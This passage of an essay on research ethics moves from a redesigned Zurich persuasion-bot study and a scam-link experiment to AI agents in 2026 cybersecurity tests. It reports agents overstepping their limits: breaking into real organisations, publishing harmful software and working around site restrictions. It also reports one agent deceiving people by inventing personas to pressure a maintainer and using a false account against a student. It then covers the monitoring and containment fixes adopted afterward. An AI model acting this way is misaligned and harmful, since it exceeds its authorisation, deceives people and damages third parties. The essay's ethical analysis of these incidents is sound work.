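The Zurich study failed on personas and permission because its team invented a trauma counsellor and broke the forum moderators' rules. Both would have been failures even if the team had found other bots posting 10,000 deceptive comments a day on the forum.

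In the redesigned study, the moderators announce a two-month trial and members can opt out. Software randomly chooses which of the remaining members' posts receive an AI reply, and the other posts serve as a control group. The bots make no claims about themselves and are given no information about the posters. A month after the debriefing, the researchers ask posters what they now believe.

The r/ChangeMyView moderators would probably refuse even this study, so the researchers would have to find another forum. Forums that agree may be friendlier to AI than those that refuse, so the results might not apply everywhere. The paper should report this limitation, which is reasonable to accept in exchange for permission. The study would be just as acceptable on a forum that had never had a bot, so its justification doesn't depend on existing misuse.

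Suppose a platform finds a network of accounts sending people links to a fake investment site. If the platform can redirect the links to a warning, it can usually delete the messages instead, so redirecting them needs a further justification. One possible justification is that a warning at the moment of clicking teaches people to recognise the next scam, which silent deletion can't do. The platform could test this by deleting a random half of the messages, replacing the links in the other half with links to a warning, and comparing how often the two groups of recipients fall for later scams.

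Everyone in this test gets a defence against the scammers, and researchers don't know in advance which defence is better. The warning should appear before anyone can enter personal details. *Spamalytics* gave no such warning. People who click read a scammer's lie that the platform could have removed, so the platform should stop redirecting messages if early results suggest that deletion protects people better.

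### AI agents given live internet access

The conditions so far apply to researchers who intend to involve the public. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, acted on real people and systems during tests that weren't meant to involve them. Testers can't ask permission from people they don't expect to reach, or debrief people they don't know they have reached, but they can decide whether a test needs internet access, contain and monitor it, and repair any damage.

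After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how models meant to attack fictional targets broke into three real organisations' systems. The models were told in their instructions that the test environment had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left it connected.

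The most serious harm was access to a database holding several hundred rows of a real organisation's data. In another incident, a model published harmful software, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs and began notifying the organisations four days later. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, that the first search had missed. A search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious, and by then Anthropic had notified everyone affected.

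The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately connected its agents to the internet so that they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer, who refused. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that AISI briefed the authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre, on the day it discovered the problem.

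AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. That seems right if harm means damaged computers or stolen data, but the agent did burden people. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student in Texas warned the maintainer about the code, and that the agent then used a false account to try to discredit the student. As with the Linux patches, volunteers also spent time protecting their project from somebody else's test. If AISI had proposed such contact as a deliberate experiment, it would have failed the conditions on false personas and permission.

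AISI is partly excused because it did not intend to use these people as subjects. But that excuse weakens once testers know what their agents may do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that one model, Claude Mythos 5, took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs. If each new run under the same conditions had the same chance of this, ten more runs would have a 90% chance of at least one further case. This is only a rough estimate, because the runs weren't independent, as some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. Still, anyone who repeated the test unchanged would be knowingly exposing outsiders to a substantial risk, and a reviewer should treat the repeat much like a deliberate test.

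AISI and Anthropic have both changed their rules. AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its testers must now justify each decision to allow open access. AISI is also adding tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and checks that agents can complete their tasks as intended. These checks matter because a faulty task led some agents to infer that they could succeed only by exceeding its limits.

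Anthropic paused its own tests briefly and its outside partners' tests for longer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for anyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, cybersecurity tests should have no internet access, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. Prompts should state the permitted targets and phrase limits as instructions. For example, a prompt should tell the model not to use the internet rather than say that there is no internet, which may turn out to be false. A monitor should end any run that exceeds its limits.

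Live monitoring is probably the most important of these changes, because a stopping rule can't protect anyone until somebody notices that a test has broken it. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents' behaviour had begun three days earlier. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August.

Claude also interacted with real websites outside the July tests. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes less serious cases from evaluations and everyday work, in which Claude worked around restrictions or submitted a form it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal and notified each agency involved. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live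 web access for its internal evaluations.

### Background scanning as an excuse

In one of the July incidents, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets before breaking into one. The scan probably did almost no harm to nearly all of the others. A tester could argue that an agent's contact makes little difference because search engines, security companies and criminals already send websites constant automated requests, some of which probe for weaknesses. But the scan would have done just as little harm to a server that nobody else was scanning, so the existing traffic adds little to this argument.

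Scanning does not excuse the break-in, because a request that a server rejects does not expose anyone's data. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. The activity may have blended in with other traffic, or their monitoring may have been poor. Nobody seems to have compared these agents' contact with the ordinary traffic on the same systems.

An unnoticed intrusion can still do harm, because an organisation can't replace stolen passwords until it knows that somebody has them. The models got in by basic methods, and criminals could have used the same weaknesses, so warning the organisations was more urgent. The warnings may have left the organisations safer than before, but they received them only because Anthropic went back through its records after another company's incident.

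Background scanning is a more legitimate comparison when reviewers assess a test before it begins. Even after testers have sealed and checked the environment and arranged live monitoring, there is a small chance that an agent will send a stray request to a real server. A reviewer can reasonably compare that risk with the requests that servers receive every hour, as in the *Menlo Report*'s example of malicious software that might escape despite precautions. The comparison can't justify leaving the connection open.
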